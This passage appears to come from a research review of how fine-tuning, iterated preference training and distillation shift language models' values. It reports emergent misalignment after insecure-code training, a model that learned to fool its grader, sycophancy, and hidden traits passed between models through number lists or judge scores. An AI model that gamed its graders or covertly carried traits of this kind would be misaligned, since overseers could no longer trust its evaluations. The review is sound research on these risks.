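The account is better at explaining results than at predicting them. Wrong medical advice could come from a malicious character or a sarcastic one, as Marks and colleagues note, and presumably also from an incompetent one. The account doesn't predict which of these the model will come to resemble, or explain why GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time instead of always. Marks and colleagues say they don't know how complete the account is.

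### Do values share a direction?

A second explanation is that many harmful behaviours might depend on the same direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If training the model to produce insecure code pushes its activations in that direction, the model would also become more likely to give malicious advice.

Interventions support this. In work that Betley and colleagues review, researchers raised or lowered misalignment by adding or subtracting such a direction. Suppressing the direction during fine-tuning also reduced misalignment substantially. One group found that training on insecure code strengthens a feature associated with "toxic" characters, and that this feature then becomes active on requests unrelated to code.

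A single scale from good to bad is too simple to explain these changes, however. The models trained to comply with harmful requests did not also become malicious, and the warm models made more errors but did not refuse less often. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found two main directions among the values in its test, one from safe to unsafe values and the other from emotion to logic. Datasets of bad financial, medical and sports advice all pointed in nearly the same direction in a Llama model, and training on them led to similar value rankings.

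The two explanations are compatible, because a direction could be how the model represents a kind of character. Marks and colleagues think character traits do work roughly like this. Since the code was the same in the control where users asked for flawed code, whatever direction the training strengthened must depend on something like the apparent intent behind an answer, and not on its content alone.

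### Predicting changes from the data

If values correspond to directions, it should be possible to predict how a dataset will change them before any training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tests this in three steps:

1. For each value v, the researchers derive a direction w_v from the model's activations on example answers in the values test.
2. For each training example, they subtract one set of activations from another. With DPO, they subtract those on the rejected answer from those on the chosen one. With SFT, they subtract those on the answer the model would have given itself from those on the example answer.
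3. They project each difference d onto the value's direction, which means taking the dot product d · w_v, and average the result over the dataset.

A high average for a value means the data push the model towards whatever distinguishes answers with that value. The averages are useful only for comparing values, because the directions may share a component that almost any dataset would match. The researchers therefore rank the values by their averages and compare this ranking with the actual changes after training.

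The predictions were generally better than chance, and a 1% sample of a dataset gave similar results. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with text embeddings, which don't depend on the model being trained. Embeddings did better than activations for SFT but worse for DPO.

The most interesting case was the buggy code that had lowered some of Olmo's safety-related values. The embeddings failed to predict this. They mainly represent what a text is about, and these texts were about ordinary programming. The activations predicted the changes moderately well, so Olmo evidently processes faulty code and less safe answers in partly similar ways, even though their subjects seem unrelated to a reader. The insecure-code experiments would lead one to expect such a link.

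Refusals may account for much of the method's success. Many values in the test change along with refusals, so a method that detected only whether a dataset makes refusals more or less common could rank most of the changes correctly. Keeping only the main directions that the values share sometimes improved the predictions slightly. However, the full method sometimes beat a ranking based on refusals alone, and it predicted whether refusals would rise or fall, which the refusal scores can't do. The method doesn't predict how large a change will be, so it didn't predict that the bad-advice datasets would make the Llama models openly misaligned.

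For *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, researchers trained four base models on one value at a time. They did this for 49 values, once with DPO and once with SFT, and measured the effect on 66 values in scenarios where two values called for different actions. If a model's average score for a value is a before training and a′ afterwards, the effect is

(a′ − a)/(1 − a) for a rise, and (a′ − a)/a for a fall.

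A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the remaining gap and counts as 0.5, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5.

The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted these side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05, so obvious pairs like creativity and innovation are a poor guide to side effects in general. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45, which explains only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. No measure of similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training for honesty may affect kindness differently from how training for kindness affects honesty.

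The pattern of similarities between values was much the same in the Olmo and Qwen models, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is some evidence that the connections come from the human writing all these models learn from, as both explanations suggest, rather than from one developer's training.

Side effects also vary from prompt to prompt. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained Qwen models on insecure code and bad advice. They then tried to predict how harmless each test answer would be from the activations its prompt had produced before training. These activations explained 22% to 52% of the variation, depending on the dataset and the test. Training also changed the activations on test prompts much as it did on training prompts, especially where the two kinds of prompt had been similar to begin with. Betley and colleagues saw the same tendency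 in behaviour. Their models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to answer in the form of Python code. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model only on ordinary questions could therefore miss misalignment that appears when a request resembles the training data.

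## What happens when training is repeated on a model's own answers

Developers usually train an assistant more than once, updating it with new feedback. A new round often starts from the model the last round produced and uses answers that model wrote. A leaning too small to notice after one round can then affect the reference model, the training data and even users' opinions in the next.

### When the reference model moves

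Suppose that the reward r stays fixed and that each round takes the previous round's model as its reference. The first round's exact solution multiplies the original probabilities π₀ by exp(r/β) and rescales them. The second round multiplies the result by the same factor again, so after n rounds

πₙ ∝ π₀ · exp(nr/β) = π₀ · exp(r/(β/n)).

This gives the same result as a single round at β/n. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive this equivalence for "reference resets", which some developers use on purpose.

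In the immigration example, the model initially supports immigration in 10% of its answers, and those answers score 1 point higher than neutral ones. At β = 1, each round of training multiplies the odds of a supportive answer by 2.72.

| Round | Share of support | KL from the last reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
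| 4 | 86% | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.04 | 1.96 |

When the reference model is updated each round, the penalty keeps each round's change small but doesn't limit the total change. A developer who monitored only the penalty would therefore see nothing unusual. If the original model had stayed the reference, all five rounds would have aimed at 23%. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) therefore treats the two set-ups as having different objectives.

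If the reward changes between rounds, the exponent is the sum of all the rounds' rewards divided by β. Random errors partly cancel across rounds, but a bias shared by all the reward models adds up. At β = 1, a bonus of 0.1 for defending immigration multiplies the odds of such an answer by 1.1 after one round and by 7.4 after twenty. Such a bias could arise if every round's reward model is built on the same base model, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some of their base model's leanings. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a similar problem in repeated DPO, where noisy labels in one round distort the model, which then becomes the reference for the next round and distorts its objective.

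The equivalence holds only for exact solutions. In practice, Ackermann and colleagues got better true results from resets than from a single run with a lower β. They argue that resets lead training to regions where small changes to the model barely affect the reward, and that reward models are more accurate there.

### Optimising against a fixed reward model

Moving far from the original model can do harm only if the reward model misjudges some answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of such errors. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people to label pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

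The smaller reward model's score kept rising during training. The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell, a pattern called over-optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed

R = d(a − b · ln d) for reinforcement learning, and

R = d(a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling,

which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the reward model and its training data. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning and at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n. The whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence in the first formula and at 4 times in the second. Reinforcement learning also needs much more KL to reach its peak, so a given divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under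 both methods.

Part of the shortfall arises because choosing high-scoring answers also favors answers whose scores are too high by chance. If a score is the true quality plus an error that varies just as much, only half of each extra point reflects better quality on average. Gao and colleagues point out that this would only slow the improvement, so the decline must have another cause. A likely cause is that training finds unusual answers that the reward model systematically overrates.

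Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In these runs the KL penalty worked like stopping early, because it limited how far the model moved but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

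DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4 judges quality. A model can also exploit a judge. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics with another Qwen model grading it, its true accuracy collapsed once it learned to fool the grader.

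All these curves measure overall quality, so they don't show which values go wrong first, or whether a model's stance on immigration could change while its gold score stayed the same.

How far a developer can safely go depends on the preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model training as choosing among answers whose true quality varies with standard deviation s. If the developer has M comparisons, allows a KL divergence of K, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, the average gain is at most

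s · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, the amount of data determines the limit, and letting the model move further can't raise it. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from 10,000 to 100 million, raises the limit by only about 40%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, their curve, based on √(ln M), explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so for that model the experiment confirms steeply diminishing returns but not the exact formula. They haven't yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training the language model, only by selecting or reweighting answers it had already written.

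### Collecting new preferences each round

A developer who reuses the same comparisons in every round trains the model further without learning anything new about what people want. The usual remedy is to have raters compare the latest model's answers and then to retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human raters and provided preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. The language model had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on these preferences had 70 or 160 million.

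Over the four rounds, the trained reward models came to agree more closely with the simulated raters. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, this collapse no longer occurred when training restarted from the SFT model, however the preference data was handled. Gains became smaller after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained.

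Pooling the comparisons from all the rounds worked best. Using only the newest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked better than a single round but worse than pooling. Combining old and new reward models helped little when the models were smaller. With larger models, averaging their scores, or taking the lowest score as a precaution, worked almost as well as pooling the comparisons.

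The most robust starting point for each round was the original SFT model. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest model, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its answers had become so uniform that training had little variety left to select from. Starting from a blend of the latest model's parameters and the parameters it had started from led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

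These results suggest that restarting removes any value drift that has built up in the model itself. They provide less evidence about drift in the feedback, because the simulated raters applied the same standard in every round, regardless of what the language model wrote.

### When the model supplies the answers to compare

Raters can choose only among the answers they see, and in repeated training the current model writes most of them. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that if the model's better answers also tend to share some other trait, training can strengthen that trait even though raters don't favour it.

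The mix of answers can matter even without such a confusion. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO in which an answer's reward is its average win rate w against the sampled answers. In this report's notation, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(w/β).

In an invented example, raters compare a good answer A, a slightly less popular answer B and a rambling answer C. They prefer A to B 73% of the time, A to C 99% and B to C 98%. The table shows how the mix of sampled answers affects the result at β = 0.1.

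| Share of A, B and C in the samples | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Factor on the odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.65 | 0.44 | 8.0 |

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B, and prefer both to a rambling answer. When most of the model's samples are poor, A and B both win nearly every comparison, so training hardly separates them. Once the model has stopped rambling, A and B are mostly compared with each other, and the same rater preferences push the model much harder towards A. This is useful if A is more accurate. But if A and B are two reasonable positions on immigration, improving the model's general quality reduces the diversity of its opinions.

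Chen and colleagues also analyse training in which each round's model supplies both the next samples and the next reference. They prove that the model can collapse onto one answer if raters' preferences follow a consistent order, or oscillate if the majority preferences are circular. Suppose most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When the model mostly gives A, comparisons favour C. Once C is common, they favour B, and then A again. With large enough updates, the swings don't fade. A developer who compared two successive versions might wrongly report that the raters' values had changed.

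Neither outcome is inevitable. The analysis identifies settings under which training settles down, which involve the strength of the updates, the share of samples from the current model and how far the reference moves in each round. The obvious precautions are to keep some outside answers in the comparisons and to update the reference only partly.

### Training on self-generated text

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the mix of answers in its data, with no reward pushing it in one direction. A model repeatedly fine-tuned on perfect samples of its own answers therefore wouldn't change. But real samples are finite, which is one cause of *model collapse*, the loss of variety and quality in models trained on the output of earlier models.

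Suppose a model defends immigration in 10% of its answers. The developer samples 100 answers at random, without favoring either view, trains the next model to match them exactly, and repeats this with each new model. The first sample will typically contain between 7 and 13 supportive answers, and the next round starts from whatever share came up. The share changes randomly from round to round until it reaches 0 or 100%, which takes about 65 rounds on average. It then stays there, because later models have no examples of the other answer to learn from. Support disappears in 90% of such sequences and reaches 100% in the other 10%.

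Keeping the original data limits random drift. Suppose the developer trains each model on the original 100 examples plus every later batch. The batch in round t is 1/t of the data, so it adds variance proportional to 1/t², and the sum of these terms is finite. In this example, the standard deviation of the share never exceeds 2.4 percentage points, no matter how many rounds follow. But keeping the original data doesn't protect against systematic bias. If the developer generated each batch by always taking the most likely answer, the new batches would contain no support for immigration and would gradually outnumber the original examples.

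In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether real models strengthen their own traits in this way. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, cynicism about human nature and a superstitious belief in luck. In each cycle, they sampled answers from the latest model and used them to train a fresh copy of the initial model. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

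Traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough examples per cycle, a mystical and effusive manner lasted for 20 cycles without growing stronger. The few cases of amplification were fragile. Belief in luck grew when the model was initially trained on 24 examples, but when it was initially trained on 26, the belief nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, 12 of 270 trials showed amplification.

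Roe and colleagues cite earlier work that found that political bias grows over training cycles in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Their new experiments cover more traits and larger models, but none of the seven traits is a political stance, so the results don't directly overturn the earlier finding.

With DPO, by contrast, the mystical manner and belief in luck both increased over the cycles and became extreme in some runs. In these runs, each cycle continued from the latest model, which also served as the reference and supplied the chosen answers, while the initial model supplied the rejected ones. When each cycle restarted from the initial model instead, amplification mostly disappeared, and in the one exception it stopped after the second cycle.

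The contrast fits the mathematics, because SFT on a model's own answers has no built-in direction, while this use of DPO rewards the same departure from the initial model in every cycle and measures the penalty from a reference that keeps changing. However, the experiment assumes that users always prefer the newer model's answers and doesn't test whether they do.

In SFT, models whose traits were amplified usually became less coherent, and the luckiest model produced little except emojis. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural deterrent, since no developer would release such a model. The deterrent is weaker for DPO, where many models became more superstitious but still gave coherent answers.

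### When people's opinions change too

Models can influence people's opinions, and developers then collect new feedback from those same people. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can entrench beliefs, including false ones, across a population.

The mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 people, all estimating an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making independent, noisy observations and combines them with the AI's estimate, weighted by their trust in it, λ₂. The AI combines everyone's estimates, each with weight λ₁. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly contains their own earlier views, so they count those views twice.

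If the AI system becomes one unit more confident, each person gains λ₂ units of confidence, and the AI then gains λ₁λ₂ back from each of them, or (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ in total. If this total is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence comes in at a constant rate, so the group becomes certain of an estimate dominated by early errors. If the total is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 people, the total exceeds 1 when λ₁ and λ₂ are both above 0.1.

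That threshold is low for a product with millions of users only if λ₁ stays the same as the group grows. An AI system that averaged its users' opinions would give each a weight of 1/(N − 1), and the number would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than an equally confident estimate of their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups. The model concerns a quantity with a true value, so it applies to disputes about immigration or abortion only by analogy.

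Their simulation does use such disputes. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, and another copy played an authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. After 200 rounds on each of four topics, opinions had converged near one end of the scale. The result held in eight runs, but the design makes agreement likely. The researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. As copies of one model, the simulated people may also share its leanings and be easier to persuade than real people. The simulation involved no training, so it doesn't show what preference training would add.

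Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in 837,989 WildChat conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. If models trained on newer human data narrow people's ideas, diversity should start falling faster when a new version replaces an old one.

Qiu and colleagues found that the diversity of concepts among users fell at all three version changes with enough data. But over the whole year, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one wasn't (p = 0.07). The researchers call the evidence early-stage and are not certain why the drops occurred.

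These data have two other limits as evidence for the hypothesis. The concepts in a message show what someone wrote about, which can change with the tasks they bring to a chatbot even if their values stay the same. And a drop after an update would at most show that models influence people, not that the altered opinions returned as feedback and changed the next model. A developer could test whether this feedback changes later models by randomly assigning users to different versions of a model, training a separate model on each group's later feedback, and comparing the values of the resulting models.

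### Is selection for alignment a limited resource?

Each round of training also gives developers another chance to correct a model. According to a post on the blog of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, developers can do only a limited amount of selection for alignment, and models may drift in areas that tests don't cover.

Simple arithmetic suggests that selecting among trained models improves each trait only slightly when there are many traits. Suppose a developer trains eight versions of a model and releases the one with the best total score on 100 independent traits. On average, that version is 1.42 standard deviations above the mean in total, but only 0.14 on each trait. A trait left out of the total gains nothing. Aouad and colleagues derived a similar limit for preference data, where each further gain requires many times more comparisons. Developers also select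 for ability, speed and cost, which reduces how much they can select for other traits.

Scarcity alone doesn't produce drift, though. Something has to move the untested values, and they have to be fairly independent of the tested ones.

There is good evidence that training can change values nobody is testing. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Arora and colleagues found that training models for creativity made them refuse fewer harmful requests. Without such pressure, however, values may stay the same. The traits that Roe and colleagues tracked through repeated SFT mostly persisted or faded, and Google DeepMind found that Gemini's later training hardly changed the behaviours it measured.

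The assumption of independence is more doubtful. In the emergent misalignment experiments, training on insecure code also changed how models answered questions about ethics and power. If good behaviour generalises as widely, selecting for honesty in a few hundred tests could make a model more honest in situations that no test covers. But good behaviour on tests doesn't always extend to other situations. The extra errors that Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made mostly didn't show up in standard tests of knowledge.

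Developers can also restart each round from the same earlier model, as Wolf and colleagues did. This keeps drift from accumulating in the parameters but loses some of the progress. To improve selection, developers can use models to write and grade many more tests than people could. But these models may miss the same problems as the model they test, and using a test to decide which model to release makes the test a target, with the same risk of over-optimisation as a reward model.

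An experiment could test the argument. A developer would write a large set of value tests, split it randomly in half, and use only one half in training and release decisions for several generations of models. If each generation did as well on the unused tests as on the others, selection on some values would evidently be protecting the rest, which would count against the argument. A steadily widening gap between the two scores would support it. The experiment would provide little evidence about values that neither half covers, so the original set would have to be much broader than the ones developers now use.

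## How values pass from one model to another

Much post-training data now comes from other models. In distillation, a teacher model writes the example answers that people used to write. A judge model can also compare answers in place of human raters. Either way, the new model learns from another model's habits of judgement, including some that its developers never looked for.

### Written principles and the model that applies them

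Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is the best-known way to replace raters. Developers write a list of principles in ordinary language, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer, and a model applies them:

1. The model answers a prompt, reads one of the principles, criticises its own answer and writes a revision.
2. SFT trains the model to give revised answers straight away.
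3. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each new prompt. A judge model reads both, together with a principle, and chooses one.
4. A reward model learns to predict the judge's choices, and preference training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Character training uses similar steps to give an assistant traits such as curiosity or candour. Developers put a description of the character in a model's prompt, collect answers that fit it, and then train on those answers with the description removed from the prompt. Afterwards, the model should act in character without being told to.

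The principles leave many cases open, so the judge has to interpret them. Suppose a principle requires fair treatment of political questions. One judge might call an answer about immigration fair if it gives both sides equal space, while another might call it fair if it gives more space to the side with better evidence. Both readings fit the principle, but the trained model learns only the one its judge used. Zhang and colleagues asked models to apply OpenAI's published rules, and the models disagreed in this way about a science curriculum that left out evolution.

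A judge model also changes how disagreement appears in the data. If 55 of 100 raters prefer answer A, the labels split 55 to 45, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. A judge model that gives A a 55% probability, but always outputs its likelier choice, picks A every time. The data then look as if everyone agrees, and the loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows. Recording the judge's probability would preserve the 55%, but it would measure one model's uncertainty rather than disagreement among people.

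Judge models also have biases, such as the preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in commercial models. A developer can discover such a bias by comparing the judge's choices with those of human raters, but this check is much less useful when the answers are meaningless to a human reader.

### Hidden preferences in labels and scores

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B continue lists of numbers, five times per prompt. They used a second copy as the judge and calculated the log probability it gave each continuation under two prompts, one saying that the judge loved cats and one neutral. The continuation that gained the most log probability from the cat prompt became the chosen answer, and the one that gained the least became the rejected answer.

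The researchers then trained the first copy on these labels with SFT, DPO or both. When asked to pick its favourite from five animals, it favoured the judge's animal more than a control model did. Swapping the labels had the opposite effect. Transfer was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas, and a second round of training sometimes strengthened the transfer. Each label contained only one bit, and every list had come from a model with no particular preference for any animal.

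This design makes the hidden preference unusually easy to learn, because subtracting the neutral score removes nearly everything else that affects the judge's scores. A real judge's scores would still include those other influences, as did the scores in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026). Kim and Choi used GRPO to train small Llama and Qwen models to write lists of invented words or numbers, and the reward was the log probability that a judge assigned to each list. In the main experiments, the judge was a copy of the student's own starting model that had been prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. Each run was paired with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal.

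The experiment covered 46 valid combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. In 18 of them the student moved reliably towards its judge's animal (one of these results was marginal), and in none did it move reliably the other way. The effects were small. In four combinations with fine-tuned Llama judges, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed between twins by 4% to 18%, and the animals that the students named when asked hardly changed.

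Kim and Choi also traced how the preference passed from one model to another. Judges of invented words favoured words that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges of number lists favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. Telling a judge that it hated the animal mostly left its number preferences unchanged. Much of the signal therefore came from the presence of the animal's name in the prompt rather than from any attitude towards the animal. This effect is closer to an association between words than to a value. But the researchers report that judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers also passed on those dispositions, which matter more to users than a favourite animal does.

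### Learning to love cats from lists of numbers

These experiments adapted a finding about teachers that Cloud and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint and in *Nature* in 2026. They called it *subliminal learning*: a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data that have no apparent connection with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual set-up:

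1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student starts as a copy of the same model and never sees the prompt about cats.
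4. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

The student may name cats far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen 2.5 7B. It also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning.

Cloud and colleagues supported the finding with a theorem. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* as showing that, under suitable conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher if it had the same initial weights as the teacher.

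The first small step of training shows why. Suppose that both models start from the same weights, and that learning to love cats has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs have then changed by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to JᵀJδ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

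δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|²,

which is never negative. So whatever the input is, imitating the teacher doesn't move the student's weights against the change that made the teacher love cats. If the two models' outputs differ at all, to this level of approximation, it moves them partly along that change.

The argument works only if J is the same for both models, so they must start from the same weights. If the student starts from different weights, reproducing the same numbers may require changes unrelated to cats. The theorem also guarantees only the direction in which the student moves, so the change may be too small to notice. In the usual set-up, the teacher has a prompt about cats instead of altered weights, so the theorem applies only by analogy.

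### What the student picks up

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait in the models' activations. To find a direction for an animal, they subtracted the teacher's average activations under a neutral prompt from its average activations under a prompt about loving that animal. Training the student on the teacher's numbers produced a similar direction in the student.

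Two interventions suggest that this direction accounts for most of the effect. When the researchers removed it from the teacher while the teacher was writing numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they reversed the change along the student's own direction after training, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared. For four of the 16 animals they tested, pushing the original model along the direction never made it name the animal, and preferences for those four didn't transfer through numbers either. A trait evidently passes most easily if the model can represent it as one simple shift in its activations. It is unknown whether this is true of a trait like even-handedness about immigration.

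Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The matrices' rank limits how complicated the change can be. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both grew weaker at higher ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

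They conclude that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. However, Tang and colleagues found it without LoRA when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small model. They used plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found insufficient, but with a much higher learning rate than the usual optimisers need. So neither LoRA nor a particular optimiser seems to be necessary, though a developer would find it hard to predict whether a given run will pass on a given trait.

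Other follow-ups add to these findings but don't make transfer much easier to predict. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that related traits tend to transfer together, though the effects for individual traits vary a lot. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that an image generator drew cats more often when its text prompts were processed by a student trained on a cat-loving teacher's numbers.

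### Whether the weights have to match

Early results suggested that traits transfer only when teacher and student are the same model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from the other model family. Blank and colleagues proposed that this is because different models represent the same trait differently. Pushing OLMo along its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting number lists generated by a Qwen model with that trait.

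Tang and colleagues tested the condition by varying what teacher and student had in common. Two models can start pretraining with the same random weights but read their data in a different order, so their final weights are related but different. For each setup, the researchers trained many students on number lists and counted how many had a stronger preference for the animal than every control student. The table shows these counts and the median gain in the animal's probability among the successful runs.

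| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

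Transfer can therefore happen without matching weights, but matching weights make it far more likely and usually much stronger. The modest median gains for unrelated models are overstated, because they leave out runs that failed to beat the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability. Most of the detailed experiments also used very small models that had never been trained as assistants.

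How often a teacher model uses each number may help explain how a trait could cross between models. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the training lists with random ones, drawing each number as often as the biased teacher had used it. This destroyed every pattern in the order of the numbers, but 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. If loving elephants makes several models favour some of the same numbers, those numbers could carry the preference from one model to another. The experiment doesn't establish this, because each teacher and student came from the same model. Other researchers found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger assistants.

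Transfer between models was easier with *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and a common origin gave no consistent advantage. But these probabilities include the probability of the word "bear". In a version of the method that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer. A developer who checked only the text would find no mention of bears and would miss the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which are the most direct route for the preference to reach the student.

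### Political opinions in answers to unrelated questions

Favourite animals are easy to measure, but they aren't values that people argue about. Liu and colleagues tried something similar with opinions. They had trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on unequal mixtures of two groups' survey answers, and they selected pairs of these models with opposed opinions. In one pair, one model agreed with Democrats on 72% of the questions where it matched either party, and the other on 26%.

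Each model in a pair acted as a teacher and answered the same 5,000 questions from one of three datasets. WinoGrande has questions about what an ambiguous word refers to, with two numbered options. MMLU has multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems that the teachers solved in writing. The researchers then trained three smaller models as students on the teachers' answers and measured the gap in opinions between the two students of each pair. The table gives average gaps in percentage points, first on the survey questions covered in the teachers' own training and then on the rest.

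| Model | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama-3.1-8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B students | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B students | 5.6 | 3.8 |

On average, students moved towards their teacher's side for every dataset, pair of groups and student model. The effect is weak, since the students reproduced only 2% to 9% of their teachers' gap on the covered questions. For Qwen, 1.5 points is about one or two changed answers out of the 100 covered questions about party. The averages cover 45 pairs of students per model, so they are steadier than any single comparison, but I trust the OLMo result much more than the Qwen one.

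The theorem can't explain these gaps, because none of the students shared a teacher's starting weights. On the covered questions, the OLMo students changed most, even though the Llama students were closest to the teacher. The results look more like the weak transfer between different models that Tang and colleagues found, or like ordinary learning from answers that were less neutral than they seemed.

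WinoGrande is a plausible example of the second kind. The opinion training had taught the teachers to favour certain option numbers as well as certain views. Two opposed teachers differed by as much as 65 percentage points in how often they answered "1" to WinoGrande questions. A student that copied this habit could seem to have acquired an opinion when it answered numbered survey questions. Liu and colleagues reply that transfer also occurred with MMLU, where the teachers chose each letter about equally often, and with GSM8K, which has no answer options.

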